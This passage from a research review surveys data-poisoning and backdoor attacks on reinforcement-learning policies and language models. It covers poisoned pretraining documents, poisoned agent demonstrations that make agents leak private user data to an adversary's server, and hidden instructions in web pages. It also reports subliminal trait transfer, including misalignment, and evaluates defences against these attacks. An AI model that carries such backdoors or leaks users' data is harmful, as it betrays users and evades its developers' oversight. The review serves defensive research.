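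2. Many deployed systems train on inputs that outsiders partly control.
3. More access cannot reduce what the best adversary can achieve.

Therefore, outsiders may be able to steer such systems through their training.

### How much the argument proves

The experiments by Lu and colleagues support the claim about small policies, but only within narrow limits. Their adversary practised on millions of training runs and controlled the whole message at every step, during and after training. Someone who edits web pages rarely has that much practice or control.

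Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, and there is good evidence that outsiders control some of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could alter up to 6.5% of the text from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a public collection of training text. An adversary might also infiltrate a contractor that supplies data for later training, although researchers have studied this route less.

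The claim about access follows from a simple comparison. Let A be the set of strategies open to a weak adversary and B the set open to a stronger one. If B contains every strategy in A, then

best score in B ≥ best score in A

because the stronger adversary can always do what the weaker one would have done.

This is true by definition, but it supports less than it seems to, because it compares two adversaries facing the same learner, and moving from a pole-balancing network to a language model changes the learner. An outsider with access to a language model's training data also usually cannot do everything that Lu and colleagues' adversary could. The outsider can write whole documents, including the answers the model learns to give, but cannot attach a message to every training example.

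The comparison also concerns the best strategy that exists, which an adversary may not find. Suppose a weak adversary has 10 possible strategies, one of which works, and time to test them all. A stronger adversary has 1,000, and again only that one works. If it tests 10 at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the one that works.

The argument is therefore a good reason to test larger systems, but it doesn't show that they are vulnerable. Researchers have tested language models directly, usually with adversaries that control more than a redundant input.

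### Poisoned documents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, so a poisoned document supplies both an input and a target. This is more like altering rewards than appending messages, so successful poisoning does not show that the results on redundant inputs hold for larger models. Successful poisoning does show how little of the training data an outsider may need to control.

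Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. Larger models trained on more clean text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter.

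The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded at every model size with 250. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. If the estimate for DOLMA applied to the largest model's training data, an adversary could alter over 1,600 times as much text as the attack required.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller data set, and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

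The linear learner in the poisoned pole task suggests why clean data might matter so little. Its ordinary training never changed the trigger's weight.

This cannot be the whole explanation for neural networks, because clean training did weaken one backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

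Making a model produce gibberish is also a crude form of control. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

### Agents that learn from poisoned demonstrations

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a more harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned language models on records of agents using a shop's software tools (the τ-Bench benchmark) or navigating websites (WebArena). In the poisoned records, the agent encountered a trigger and then sent private information about the user or the task to the adversary's server.

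The table shows how often the trained agents did this when the trigger appeared.

| Benchmark | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 40 | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 4,000 | 100 | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 45,000 | 225 | Above 0% |
| WebArena | 45,000 | 454 | 99.1% |

The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples in τ-Bench, the attack success rate was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

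In WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4%. As with shortcuts, a feature seems easier to plant if the model can readily extract it.

The planted action also has to fit the task for the attack to stay hidden. When the trigger sent the agent to the adversary's website instead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

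#### Poisoning what a teacher sees

An adversary can influence training data without supplying it. Developers often let a strong teacher model explore websites or tools, then train a smaller student model on records of what the teacher did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. The teacher sometimes followed them, and the resulting records made up 2.3% of the training data in WebArena and 5% in τ-Bench.

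When the same instructions appeared after training, the student leaked information in 91.7% of WebArena tasks and 100% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 41% and 17% before training. Part of the increase may reflect greater general skill, because training also raised the student's completion rate on WebArena from 0.6% to 16.3%. A student trained on clean records would be a better comparison.

This attack comes closest to the general argument, since the adversary controls only something the teacher observes. But the hidden text contains instructions rather than redundant input, and the attack works because the teacher already tends to follow instructions it reads.

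#### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. Poisoned examples had made up 50% and 25% of these models' original data, so a backdoor planted with a smaller share might be easier to remove.

They then tried reinforcement learning on a τ-Bench model with 5% poisoning, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable. The 200 training tasks contained no trigger, and the reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

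| Passes over the tasks | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent improved at its task and kept the backdoor, because nothing in this training penalised the leak. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the information and then completed the task would have earned the full reward. The result provides little evidence about training that does penalise the leak.

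In that experiment, the backdoor came from imitation, and the reinforcement learning was clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 poisoned prompts could plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning itself, without any change to the program that computed the rewards. Their experiments used language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters that did not act as agents.

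### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A poisoned record of an agent leaking information shows the behaviour that the adversary wants, so a careful reader could find it. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait, which they call subliminal learning.

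In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a copy of the model that the teacher was based on. After fine-tuning, it named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

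Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher to write insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. A judge model still rated about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions as misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the control students.

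#### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case. A teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that gives it a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step also moves it towards the trait, unless the two steps are at right angles.

The inner products from the pole example show why. Suppose a teacher and a student are linear models that both start with weights (1, 1). A question about owls has features (1, 2), so both models give it a score of 3. Training moves the teacher's weights by 0.2 × (1, 2), to (1.2, 1.4), which raises its owl score to 4. On a prompt about numbers, with features (2, 1), the student's output is still 3, while the teacher's is now 3.8. The student takes a step of size 0.1 to reduce this difference of 0.8, which changes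 its weights to (1.16, 1.08). Its owl score rises to 3.32, although it has trained only on numbers.

If c is the size of the teacher's step and a the size of the student's, the student's owl score changes by

a·c·[φ(numbers)·φ(owls)]²

The change can never be negative because the inner product is squared. For example, if the number features are (2, −3), the inner product is −4 instead of 4. The teacher's training then lowers its output on the number prompt, but copying this lower output still raises the student's owl score by the same 0.32.

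A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. If it starts at (2, 0), its owl score is 2 and its output for the first number prompt is 4. Copying the teacher's output of 3.8 lowers its owl score to 1.92.

The experiments fit this pattern. Students reliably acquired a preference from teachers built on the same original model, but generally not from others. Preferences did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. However, the theorem does not strictly cover the main owl experiment, because that teacher's preference came from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters.

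#### Replications and failures

Later studies confirm the effect but find that it varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with three small models and found a strong effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B.

Results also differed between traits in the same model. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, and in 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. But training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

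*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. In their experiments, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

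The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. One Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

These failures are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of one small step but not the size of the effect after many steps. They also leave some of the original results unexplained. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its method, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA was responsible.

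*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a single direction in the model's activations. It reports that adding this direction to the original model produced the trait, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the effect, across a range of LoRA settings. The two explanations may be compatible, since this one concerns what the student learns and the earlier one concerns when.

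Other work has looked for the effect in more realistic data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports strong transmission of two of five traits through paraphrased text in one small model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains in which each model trains on the previous model's output. Traits that reached the first student weakened slowly along the chain but persisted.

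A trait may also be able to pass through rewards. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a trait scored a student's attempts at unrelated text, and the student trained on those scores with GRPO without ever seeing anything the judge had written. Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, trait, type of text and way of giving the judge its trait, and they describe how the transfer succeeds and how it fails. The work dates from October 2026 and needs independent replication.

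Subliminal learning supports the idea behind Lu and colleagues' attack, that training on one kind of input can change a large network's behaviour on another without leaving visible signs in the data. It is weaker evidence that an adversary could steer the result. The teacher or judge still supplies the targets or rewards, and according to a Nature Asia summary, Cloud and colleagues consider traits such as a favourite animal simplistic. The students also usually showed the trait without anyone activating it. The sensitivity to system prompts is the closest to steering, because the prompt from training works much like a trigger.

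### Triggers that never appeared in training

In an inductive backdoor, the response to a trigger follows from how the model generalises, and the training data never pair that trigger with that response. Suppose a learner outputs w × t, where t is a number in its input. Training on t = 1 with a target of 1 and t = 2 with a target of 2 gives w = 1. The learner then outputs 10 when t = 10, although 10 never appeared in training, so searching the training data for the trigger would find nothing.

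Souly and colleagues mention 2025 work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training text so that a model learned responses to particular prompts that never appeared in the text. *Lilith* (2026) also studies whether planted behaviour can extend to new triggers, and notes that earlier success rates were mostly measured with the exact trigger used in training. Its attack clusters the model's internal representations of triggered inputs on the side of the decision boundary that gives the adversary's chosen output.

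Models sometimes generalise more narrowly. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any such citation, but it responded more narrowly in tests with 42 different prefixes. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

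How a model will generalise is also hard to predict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same insecure code made copies of a model from some stages of pretraining more misaligned and copies from other stages slightly safer. An adversary that relied on this kind of generalisation would probably have to rehearse on a close copy of its target, much as Lu and colleagues' adversary did.

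### Dependence without an adversary

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal when nobody has interfered with its training. In goal misgeneralisation, a learner pursues a goal that correlated with reward during training but differs from what its designer intended. For example, a robot that trained in buildings where the charger always stood beside a red door might keep going to the red door after someone moves the charger. Lu and colleagues cite two 2022 papers on this failure, by Shah and colleagues and by Di Langosco and colleagues, and present their own method as a way to induce it deliberately.

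The learner may be identical whether an adversary chose the correlation or it arose by coincidence. The earlier regression learner, for example, ends with the same weights whether an adversary chose k, the ratio of message to state, or k arose by coincidence. As with shortcuts, an adversary adds control over the correlation and when it breaks.

Examples of goal misgeneralisation show that training can leave a policy dependent on the wrong thing, but not that an adversary can choose or exploit that dependence. Subliminal learning doesn't require an adversary either, since a developer could accidentally pass on an unwanted trait when training one model on another's output.

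This similarity would make a real attack hard to recognise. Strange behaviour in a deployed model could come from poisoned data or from ordinary misgeneralisation, and telling them apart would require evidence about who supplied the data and why. None of these language-model studies documents a real attack on a deployed system, because the researchers planted the behaviours in models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, since they did not show that a backdoor survives realistic later training. The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact.

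## Defences and what each one assumes

Good test scores cannot rule out a backdoor, so designers need other defences, which act before, during or after training. Each depends on something the designer must know or control.

### Removing inputs that outsiders control

Lu and colleagues recommend that designers first use domain knowledge to filter out information that an outsider might control. For example, the builder of a recommender system could drop the tags that sellers write. Messages that are filtered out before they reach the learner can't affect its training or steer it at test time.

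This defence works only if the designer knows which inputs outsiders control and can separate them from the rest. Tags are easy to separate, but a billboard is harder because it appears in the same camera image as the road. Lu and colleagues note that self-driving cars typically keep the useless parts of the image and learn to ignore them.

An automatic test for irrelevant inputs would save the designer this work, but messages are hard to detect this way. In the earlier regression problem, the message m is a multiple of the input s, so it predicts the target perfectly, and a test that measures how well each input predicts the target would keep it. Lu and colleagues make the same point about their own messages, which carry information about the task because they are functions of the state.

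A stricter test would measure what each input adds when the learner already has the others. In the regression problem, neither m nor s adds anything to the other, so the test would rate both as redundant and give no basis for choosing which to remove. An outsider supplies m, but that can't be determined from the numbers. A message may even add information that a simple learner can use, as the one that named the correct push did.

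Filtering an input also removes any useful information it contains. In a Cheap Talk MDP, the best achievable return is the same without the message, so the learner loses at most some help with learning. A tag in a real recommender system may contain facts about an item that appear nowhere else, so dropping it could make the recommendations worse.

### Randomising a suspected input

A designer who doesn't want to drop a suspected input can replace it with noise in some of the training examples. The input then sometimes doesn't match the state, so relying on the state becomes the better policy.

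Take the regression problem with m = s, where s has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Without noise, gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.5 on each input. Now suppose that the designer replaces m with independent noise of the same average and variance in a share p of the examples. The average product of s and m falls from 1 to 1 − p. With step size a, an update averaged over all examples changes the weights by

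change in w₁ = a·[(1 − w₁) − (1 − p)w₂]
change in w₂ = a·[(1 − p)(1 − w₁) − w₂]

For any p above 0, both changes are zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. So even a little noise makes it best to ignore the message.

The amount of noise determines how long this takes. The message and the state each start with a weight of 0.5, and each update moves a fraction ap of the message's weight to the state. With p = 0.1 and a = 0.1, the message's weight shrinks by 1% per update.

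| Share of examples with noise | Reduction per step | Steps to remove 90% of the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | About 2,300 |
| 10% | 1% | About 230 |
| 50% | 5% | About 45 |
| 100% | 10% | About 22 |

After 230 steps with 10% noise, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. Changing the message from 1 to −1 when s is 1 then lowers the output from 1 to 0.90, rather than to 0. To push the output to −0.8, the adversary would need a message of about −35 instead of −2.6, which would be much easier to notice.

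A learner that trains with this noise from the start still learns to depend on the message at first. The message's weight rises to 0.41 after 15 updates before it begins to fall, so stopping training early would leave the learner easy to steer.

The noise also makes the learner less accurate if the input turns out to be useful. Suppose the target equals m and no other input contains the same information. With 10% noise, the best weight on m falls from 1 to 0.9, so the learner's outputs are 10% too small whenever m is genuine.

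Lu and colleagues did not test randomisation as a defence. The closest evidence is that learners came to ignore the RARL adversary's messages, which were partly random. But those messages also changed during training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the randomness. Randomisation may not help in every task, since varying the redundant inputs helped in only some of the tasks that Song and colleagues tested.

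### Training on separate parts of the data

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that an adversary of limited power cannot change the outcome. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and Xu (2022) introduced what they describe as the first certification framework for poisoning in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The adversary may alter some of these episodes in any way, and the framework certifies how many altered episodes the learner can tolerate.

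A defender can obtain such a certificate by dividing the episodes into separate groups, training a policy on each group and letting the policies vote on every action. An altered episode belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 policies vote 38 to 12 for pushing left. Twelve altered episodes could reduce this to 26 to 24, and left would still win. A thirteenth could produce a tie, so the certificate for this decision covers up to 12 altered episodes.

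The drawback is that each policy learns from only a fraction of the data. With 1,000 episodes and 50 groups, each policy sees 20 episodes. The problem would be far worse for language models, where Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Certifying an answer against that many documents would require it to win by more than 500 votes, and so would require more than 500 separately trained models.

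The certificate assumes that most episodes are clean, so it offers no protection against an adversary that appends a message to every observation.

*Policy Smoothing For Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a certificate against an adversary that interferes after training, rather than during it, and adapts to the learner's defence. The certificate bounds the adversary's effect on total reward without requiring the policy to be robust at every step. It could limit the damage from a dependence the learner acquired in training, but it wouldn't reveal whether someone had planted that dependence.

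### Auditing the trained policy

Once training has finished, the designer can hold the state fixed, vary one input and record how the policy's output changes. The sensitivity in state s is

largest output at (s, m) − smallest output at (s, m)

as m runs through its possible values. In the regression problem with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, varying the message from −2 to 2 gives a sensitivity of 2. After the 230 steps of randomised training, it would be 0.2.

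An audit requires only a set of states and the ability to run the policy on chosen inputs, so it can be done without a clean environment. It also takes little compute when the message is short. Trying 50 values for each of two numbers takes 2,500 evaluations per state, or 250,000 for a hundred states. The Breakout message has 32 numbers, and trying even two values for each would give about 4.3 billion combinations. The designer would have to test a sample, and so could miss a dependence.

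Lu and colleagues' Pendulum plots are audits of this kind, although they used them to explain the attack. Their prepared learners responded so strongly to the message that an audit would probably have exposed the dependence. The plots average over ten learners, whereas a designer would audit the particular policy they intend to use.

High sensitivity to an input is suspicious only if that input should not matter. The pole's angle, for example, should affect the push, and an ally's message may have a large effect because it helped the learner.

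A designer who finds a dependence still has to remove it. If the designer fixed the message at 0 in the regression problem, the adversary could no longer steer the learner, but every output would be half its correct size. Retraining the learner without the message, or with noise added to it, would be safer.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs at test time

Lu and colleagues suggest defending against steering by checking for inputs unlike those in training. The check must cover combinations of inputs, because a combination can be new even when each value in it is familiar. In the regression problem, 1 and −1 are both ordinary values for the message, but −1 never occurs in training when s is 1.

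A Cheap Talk MDP defines the message as a function f of the state s. To change a fixed policy's behaviour, the adversary must therefore send something other than f(s), so a defender who knew f exactly could detect every attempt. A defender who didn't know f could train a second network to predict the message from the state, and flag messages that are far from the prediction. This network would make errors, so the defender would have to tolerate some deviation. Lu and colleagues did not build or test a detector.

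*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a backdoor detector that uses the policy's actions as well as its observations. Guo and Huang run the policy for 20,000 episodes in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process to the recorded steps. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and here the uncertainty is high for steps unlike any in the clean data.

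In the simplest case, the record contains one step, measured without noise, and c is the similarity between that step and a new one, from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty without any record is 1, the record reduces it to

1 − c²

A new step with a similarity of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.99. The full method measures similarity with a neural network that takes whole episodes as input. An episode in progress has no ending, so Guo and Huang attach endings from recorded episodes and average the middle half of the resulting uncertainties.

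PolicyGuard's performance is measured as the chance that it scores a random triggered step higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. It averaged 0.856 on patches in three Atari games and 0.859 on triggers in four two-player games, where an opponent's actions activate the backdoor. An older detector called STRIP reached 0.900 on the patches, but it needs the policy's action probabilities, while PolicyGuard needs only the chosen actions.

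PolicyGuard's advantage was clearer when the attack used a separate bad policy that took over whenever the trigger appeared. STRIP and several other defences did no better than guessing against this attack, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 and 0.878.

False alarms could still make the detector hard to use. Against Q-Incept, a 2025 attack, it caught 75.3% of the triggered steps in Pong and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the clean ones. If the trigger appeared in one of every 1,000 steps, 100,000 steps would produce about 75 correct alarms and 10,090 false ones. Stopping the system at every alarm would be impractical, but switching to a cautious backup policy might be practical.

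Guo and Huang also tested an adversary that knew about the detector and chose less conspicuous actions to plant. The backdoor did not work with up to 40% of the training data poisoned. Above 40%, it began to work, but the policy's ordinary performance fell and the uncertainty rose. This is encouraging, but the test covered one strategy in two games.

Collecting the clean record could take a long time outside simulation. Episodes in these experiments lasted up to 200 steps, so a robot that takes ten steps a second could have to run continuously for more than four and a half days.

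### Projecting observations onto a clean subspace

A designer can also try to remove a trigger without detecting it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. They run the suspect policy in a clean environment and record its observations.
2. They find the directions in which these observations vary most, which together form the safe subspace.
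3. In use, they project each new observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it.

The defence does not change the policy. In one test, the policy played a boxing game by reading 32 bytes of the game's memory, including one that is always 0 in ordinary play. The trigger set this byte to 255. Because the byte never varies in clean observations, the projection sets it back to 0 and leaves the rest of the observation almost unchanged.

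Bharti and colleagues assume that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. They also assume that the policy's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. With enough clean data, the return then falls short of the best possible by at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √v + ε

with high probability, where v is the variance of clean observations in the discarded directions and ε is the error from having limited data. The required number of clean samples grows in proportion to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), so halving ε takes four times as many.

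This guarantee is weak for tasks with long horizons. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100 when γ is 0.99. If L is 1 and v is 0.0001, the first term alone is 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. v would have to be 0.00000001 to bring that term down to 1.

The method can work much better in practice than the bound suggests. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, applied it to a policy that manages a mobile network from 160 measurements. Projection restored the full return against four backdoor attacks, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and eight clean episodes were enough to estimate the subspace. However, the researchers placed the triggers outside the safe subspace, so the assumption held by construction. Protection weakens when the assumption fails, and projection would not change the output of the steered regression learner.

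The defence also needs more computation as observations get larger. For observations of D numbers, finding the subspace takes on the order of D³ operations, and each projection takes D². Each projection therefore takes about 25,600 operations per step for the mobile network, and far more for images. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze, 2024) describes the compute time for this kind of defence as extensive.

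*Recover Triggered States* proposes replacing a suspicious observation with one predicted by a second network, which learns how the environment responds to actions. In a Cheap Talk MDP, such a network might also restore the message the learner would have received in training, if its predictions were accurate. However, the method's stated target is a backdoor trigger rather than a changing message.

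### Searching for triggers with a simulator

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers before the policy is deployed. It treats the search as a planning problem, in which a simulated opponent tries to find a sequence of actions that makes the policy do badly. The method needs a simulator, but not clean data or access to the policy's parameters.

The method builds a tree of possible action sequences. It sometimes tries a new action at random and otherwise explores near the most damaging action found so far. It then replays promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

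The table shows how often a search found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to search for triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race between humanoid robots | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
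| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The method found no triggers in policies without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search is not exhaustive and can miss rare triggers.

In use, Plan2Cleanse checks for opponent actions close to a known trigger. When it detects one, it simulates several alternatives to the policy's next action and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A policy without a backdoor won only 47.0% of races, so some of the gain probably came from the extra planning rather than from removing the backdoor. Testing the clean policy with the same planner would have separated the two effects. In the four-legged race, the win rate was 31.3%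 with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with projection in Atari games. The trigger was a small patch, and higher scores are better.

| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Projection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

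Projection did slightly better under attack but lowered the ordinary Breakout score by about 6%, because it alters every observation. Plan2Cleanse intervenes only when it detects a trigger. Each of its corrections in the robot races took about 2,000 simulated steps, which could be too slow for a real robot. In the mobile network, a correction needed 50 simulated steps and took 26 milliseconds on average, which was fast enough for that system.

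The search also assumes that the designer can recognise harm. By default, it looks for a low return, but an adversary that wants the cart at a particular point on the track might not reduce the return at all. Chen and colleagues let the designer specify other signs of failure, such as a robot falling over, but the designer has to think of them beforehand.

### Clean environments and untested defences

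PolicyGuard and projection both require an environment that the designer knows is free of triggers, such as the enclosed facility where Bharti and colleagues suggest test-driving a car. A designer who has only a simulator from an untrusted supplier lacks such an environment, and Daze exploits this situation. Plan2Cleanse does not need clean data, but its predictions still come from a simulator. Chen and colleagues argue that Plan2Cleanse can tolerate moderate inaccuracies because it looks only a few steps ahead, but this argument does not cover a simulator designed to deceive.

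None of these studies tested a complete defence against an adversary that learns which messages to append. The table lists the nearest evidence.

| Defence | Clean environment needed? | Evidence with appended messages | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs | No | Learners without a channel, used as a comparison in Pendulum | None |
| Randomising an input | No | Indirect, from the RARL comparison | Varying redundant inputs |
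| Certified training | No | None | Altered training episodes |
| Sensitivity audit | No | Plots by Lu and colleagues, made for analysis | None |
| Anomaly detection, Guo and Huang | Yes | None | Patches and opponents' action sequences |
| Projection, Bharti and colleagues | Yes | None | Fixed changes to memory or images, and network measurements |
| Planning, Chen and colleagues | No, but a trustworthy simulator | None | Patches and action sequences |

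Stopping a fixed patch is weak evidence that a defence would stop an adversary that can choose a new message at every step. A convincing test would also let the adversary repeat its search against learners that already have the defence. Otherwise, the result would show only that the defence stops messages prepared for an undefended learner.
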